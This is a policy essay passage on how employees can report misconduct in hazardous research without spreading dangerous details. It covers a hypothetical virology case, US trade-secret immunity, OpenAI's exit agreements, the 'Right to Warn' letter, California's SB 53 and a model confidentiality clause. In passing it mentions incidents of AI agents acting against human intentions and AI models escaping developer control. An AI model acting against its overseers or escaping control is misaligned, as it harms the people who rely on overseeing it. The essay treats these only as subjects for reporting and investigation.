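About six weeks passed between the attack and the three reports. Investigators need time to work out what happened, and a victim needs time to close the holes. A company also has its own reasons to hope that public interest will fade. We can't tell from the dates alone how much each of these contributed to the delay. A company that delays a report should therefore record its reason at the time, just as it would for a passage it leaves out.

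On 28 July, before the reports came out, METR had published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate incidents in which AI agents act against human intentions. It covered the questions an investigation should answer, the access it might need and how investigators should share their findings. A company would do well to agree to such terms before it has an incident, while it doesn't yet know which passages it will want to remove.

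## Reporting misconduct without spreading the danger

Outsiders can't investigate a problem until somebody, often an employee, tells them it exists. An employee whose organisation does hazardous work may be unable to prove her case without revealing dangerous information.

Suppose a laboratory director has told government inspectors that a modified virus can't spread between mammals, so the inspectors let staff handle it in an ordinary room. A virologist on the project knows that the virus spread between ferrets in March. The only proof is a six-page experiment record, which also lists the genetic changes that let the virus spread. Publishing the record would expose the director but also show anyone who reads it how to make the virus. If she publishes only her accusation, he can deny it, and the public can't tell who is lying.

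She can usually avoid this choice, because most people don't need to check the evidence themselves. An inspector does, but he can read the record at the laboratory, so she only needs to tell him its date and that it contradicts the form the director signed in April.

The director might alter the record before the inspector arrives. To guard against this, the whistleblower can run the record through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and give the inspector the string. He can't reconstruct the six pages of biology from the string, but if anyone changes a single word of the record, it will produce a different string. This doesn't prove that the record was accurate in the first place, and it is little use if the director deletes every copy.

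### Whom to tell, and in what order

The virologist should normally start by telling the smallest group that could fix the problem, because she can tell more people later but can't take back what she has already shared.

She first goes to a safety officer who doesn't answer to the director. If the officer is on the access list for the virus, she can tell him everything. If he isn't, she can describe the false form and ask him to find someone qualified to read the record.

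This route fails if the officer depends on the people he is supposed to investigate. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, gives the example of a company hotline that reaches a single board member, who can tell who is calling and may suppress anything embarrassing. Saunders would rather send a concern to the whole board, a relevant regulator and a government body with technical expertise at the same time. The virologist should send the accusation that widely, but show the record of genetic changes only to the one or two people who can judge it, because every extra reader might leak it.

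A short access list also makes it hard for a whistleblower to stay anonymous. If five people know about the ferrets and one of them is the director, he has only four people to suspect. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes a similar problem at AI companies, which can probably identify an anonymous whistleblower if few employees can use the reporting channel. The laboratory should therefore open its channel to everyone. The officer can also order a routine check of all the experiment records from March, so that the director can't easily tell what prompted it.

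If the officer does nothing, the virologist can go to the inspectors. They need the accusation, the location of the record and her reasons for believing that the form is false. Someone there will also have to see the genetic changes, but he can read them on site and shouldn't take a copy unless he has a safe place to keep it. This route fails if the inspectors lack the expertise to understand the record or the power to act on it. Her case is easier than some because lying to inspectors is probably illegal. If the director had told them the truth and the rules still let him use the ordinary room, she would have a danger to report but perhaps no offence.

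The inspectors may be implicated themselves, for example if their agency paid for the research and knew about the ferrets. She can then go to the agency's inspector general or to a legislator with government clearance to see such material. She can tell a legislator without clearance about the false form, but neither he nor his assistants need to know the genetic changes. An inspector general may have no authority over a laboratory that takes no government money, and a legislator may mainly want publicity or belong to the party that funded the work.

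The last route is to go public. The virologist could tell a newspaper that the laboratory misled inspectors about how dangerous one of its viruses is, and that staff have been handling it in an unsuitable room since April. She should leave out the ferrets and the genetic changes, since a capable group could learn something just from knowing that the modification worked. She should also warn the inspectors before the article appears, because it may attract thieves.

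Without the record, readers may not believe her. As a partial remedy, Saunders suggests letting an independent organisation receive confidential concerns and then announce, without giving details, that a company is behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue. Readers would still have to trust somebody, but they could trust an expert who has read the record and has no quarrel with the director.

The virologist also needs to know how long to wait before taking her accusation to someone else. In one of Saunders's examples, an employee gets no answer within the 30 days allowed by her company's policy, so she talks to a reporter and reveals as little confidential information as she can. Thirty days is reasonable for a dispute about an old report but far too long when people are handling a dangerous virus in the wrong room. If the laboratory misses a deadline, the virologist should be free to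 take her accusation to the next person, but she should not pass on the details of the genetic changes.

### What American law lets an employee reveal

American trade-secret law already makes an exception for reporting misconduct. Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code protects people from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court document filed under seal, which keeps it out of the public record. An employee who sues over retaliation may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms.

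Employers have to mention this immunity in any contract with an employee that covers trade secrets or other confidential information, or refer in the contract to a policy document that explains how to report violations. If they don't, they can still sue the employee over a leak, but they can't recover exemplary damages (extra damages meant as punishment) or legal fees. The same rules apply to contractors and consultants.

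Suppose a technician suspects that the enzyme process is illegally poisoning the river. This section allows her to show the whole recipe to an environmental official, and she only has to suspect a violation. It doesn't allow her to send the recipe to a newspaper or break into the director's computer to get it. It also doesn't help her if the pollution is legal.

The official can work for the federal government, a state or a town. That range is sensible for the enzyme process but too broad for the pathogen method, because a town official may have no secure place to store it.

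Classified information may go only to people whom the government has authorised to see it, so an employee can't give a classified file to her own lawyer just because she trusts him. This stricter rule suits the pathogen method much better, but a private laboratory's method may well not be classified, and the law may treat it as an ordinary trade secret. The laboratory therefore has to decide for itself who can receive dangerous details. It could approve nobody, or only the director's friends, so its list of approved recipients should always include someone at a public authority.

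### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. According to AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, a stake in the company he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that the agreement would have bound him for life, and that OpenAI backed down after the press reported on it. Saunders complained that the company still hadn't said clearly whether former employees who criticised it would be barred from ever selling their equity.

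A confidentiality agreement protects information that the public doesn't have, but a non-disparagement agreement can also stop people from repeating public facts or giving an honest opinion of them. If Kokotajlo had signed, he could have broken the agreement by reading a newspaper article aloud and saying that it worried him. OpenAI had good reasons to protect its trade secrets and any dangerous techniques, but it didn't need a non-disparagement agreement to do that.

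On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 others published the "Right to Warn" letter. Whistleblower Network News reported that 11 of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Of the five who still worked at either company, only one gave his name. The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They also thought ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate, because these focus on illegal activity and many AI risks are not yet regulated.

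The signatories asked AI companies to promise four things:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested benefits
- to give current and former staff an anonymous way to take such concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let them raise concerns in public as well, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property
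- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In return, they accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go to the public.

Saunders explained why the letter separates trade secrets from other confidential information. In his terms, a trade secret is information a rival could use to copy a system, while "confidential information" can mean anything the company hasn't published. If managers said in meetings that they didn't care whether their AI made fair decisions, an employee could repeat this without revealing how the system works, but a broad contract would still forbid it. He also thought employees could abuse these freedoms, for instance by using a whistleblower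 form to leak a trade secret unrelated to any risk.

However, neither the letter nor Saunders's definitions separate information that is dangerous to the world from other confidential information. The third demand protects trade secrets for their owners' benefit. The fourth, as Saunders reads it, covers all confidential information related to a concern. Taken literally, it would protect an employee who published a dangerous training technique to prove that her company was reckless, if she had tried the other routes first. The signatories, who were worried about human extinction, presumably didn't want that. The word "unnecessarily" gives a careful employee some guidance, but a contract should state the limit explicitly.

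### Whistleblower law in late 2026

California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, also protects some whistleblowers. Developers may not use a contract or policy to stop employees from making protected reports, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

Any employee is protected when she reports a violation of the law, including a false public statement about how her company manages catastrophic risks. Only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are clearly protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI expects this group to include most people whose work relates to AI safety, but a court may have to decide.

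To qualify, the danger must also come from a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The AI model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An employee who expects a smaller incident may have no protection. She would also struggle to estimate the harm, because nobody has much experience of such incidents.

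An employee may take her report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. "Federal authority" might not include members of Congress. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief the board every quarter. Employees will have good reason not to use the channel if a company lawyer, or an executive they might want to report, runs it.

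Retaliation is often hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 makes such disputes somewhat easier for covered employees by shifting the burden of proof. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the $500 million annual revenue threshold for large developers. An employee can also sue for damages, which may worry the company more.

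SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the public, even if the danger is imminent. That limit is sensible for dangerous details, but it also leaves out an employee who reveals only that her company lied. Contractors have no protection either, although they often test AI models for dangerous behaviour. An analysis from the California Legislature lists their removal among the amendments to the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late changes for narrowing who qualifies. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) is also critical but credits the state with protecting internal reports and making employers post a notice of workers' rights.

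The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover more people and more dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, employees could report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to people's health or safety, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths. They give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. It is unclear whether current law would have protected her, but she would have had a much better case under the bill. She could also have explained the weakness to that body in confidence, without revealing it to hackers.

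The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), which adds that the bill would cover independent contractors. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which works only if no senator objects. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that the defence bill's future was uncertain after the midterm elections.

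Other proposals would protect whistleblowers but weaken state law. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported that a House draft from June 2026 would have done both, with a three-year override of state laws on how companies develop models. Anthropic's draft federal bill would also protect whistleblowers while overriding some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Overriding state laws could affect whistleblowers even if Congress kept SB 53's protections for them, because an employee can report a company for failing to disclose an incident only while the company has a duty to do so. Any federal law would therefore need to replace the state duties it removes.

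Unlike SB 53, the European Union's whistleblower directive also protects family members. The Institute for Law & AI considers this important around San Francisco, where both members of a couple often work in AI. An employee there may be willing to risk her own job but not her husband's.

### The case for restraint

An employee who reports misconduct may be wrong, and need-to-know rules make this more likely because they limit what she knows. The virologist may not know that the director corrected his form a week later, or that the virus in the ordinary room is an earlier version that doesn't spread. If she is mistaken, a confidential report wastes a few hours of an inspector's time, but an accusation in a newspaper may ruin an innocent man's career. If she publishes the record, she can't take it back, and a murderer could use the genetic changes in it whether or not the director lied.

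She therefore has to decide separately whether he behaved badly and whether the details are dangerous. Having seen both the record and the form, she may be an excellent judge of his behaviour, but that doesn't make her a good judge of the danger, which her anger may lead her to underestimate. If everyone on the access list may publish whenever they feel sure, the unilateralist's curse applies.

This is a strong argument against publishing the record, but a much weaker one against reporting the director, since nobody could use the false form to make a virus.

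The hardest case is when every other route has failed and the whistleblower believes that only publishing the full record will stop the work. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the work has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Publishing the record would certainly stop the work, but it would also give a malicious group a one in 10,000 chance of causing the same pandemic. On these figures, publishing would cut the risk of that pandemic by a factor of ten.

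But suppose she could first show the record in confidence to three outside virologists, who would have a 60% chance of stopping the work by vouching for her in public. If she published only after this failed, the remaining risk would be 40% of one in 10,000, or one in 25,000. So she should ask the virologists first even if she is right about everything, unless the delay is very dangerous. The calculation also assumes that they keep the secret.

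If the virologists fail too, the calculation still favours publishing, but she would have to guess the figures. If three experts have read the record and couldn't get the work stopped, she should also wonder whether they saw something she missed. An employer shouldn't promise in advance to protect someone who publishes dangerous details. If an employee ever has a good enough reason to publish them, she can explain it to a court.

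People who ask employees to leave dangerous details out of their disclosures also have to provide a way to report misconduct that gets a response. An employee whose director ignores her reports will eventually talk to a journalist, and by then she may no longer be willing to leave those details out.

### A model confidentiality clause

An organisation can put most of this into its employment contracts. The laboratory's clause might read as follows:

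1. You must protect hazardous details, business confidences and other people's private information. Hazardous details are technical details that would help someone cause a catastrophe. The laboratory must list them in a register, and an independent expert must confirm each entry.
2. Facts about suspected misconduct are not hazardous details or business confidences, even if they appear in the same document. They include lies to inspectors, ignored warnings and broken safety rules.
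3. You may report suspected misconduct, or a serious danger that breaks no law, to the safety officer, the board, a public authority or your own lawyer. You don't need permission, and you don't have to tell the laboratory.
4. You may show business confidences to a public official or your lawyer, in confidence, if they are relevant to your report.
5. You may show hazardous details only to people on the list of approved recipients. The list must always include someone at a public authority and an outside expert, and the laboratory may not remove either of them on its own. You may tell anyone who is handling your report where the details are.
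6. If nobody has properly addressed your report within 30 days, or within two working days if people are in immediate danger, you may describe the misconduct in public. You must leave out hazardous details, business confidences and other people's private information.
7. The laboratory will not dismiss you, sue you or withhold your pay or shares because you made a report under this clause. If you reveal a hazardous detail by mistake, tell the safety officer at once, and the laboratory will treat it as a mistake. You may criticise the laboratory.
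8. Your duty to protect hazardous details continues until independent experts agree that the danger has passed, even if you leave or the laboratory closes. Your duty to protect business confidences ends five years after you leave.

In the United States, the laboratory should add the notice of trade-secret immunity. In any country, a lawyer should check the rest, since an employee may have legal rights that the clause leaves out and that a contract can't take away.

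Under this clause, the virologist could tell the inspectors about the false form on the day she discovered it. She could show the genetic changes to the approved inspector and tell his colleagues only where to find the record. If nobody acted within two working days, she could tell a newspaper that the director had misled the inspectors. She would break her contract only if she published the details of the virus.

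The director could still try to register the sentence "the virus spread between ferrets" as a hazardous detail, but the independent expert would have to agree to the entry. The director might be right that the sentence is hazardous, but the approved inspector could still read it, and the director couldn't register the fact that he had lied about it.

The clause is weakest where it relies on people outside the laboratory. A contract can't oblige a public authority to reply to a report, and the approved inspector may retire without anybody noticing. The outside expert could test the system once a year by sending a harmless practice report through it and publishing how long the reply took.
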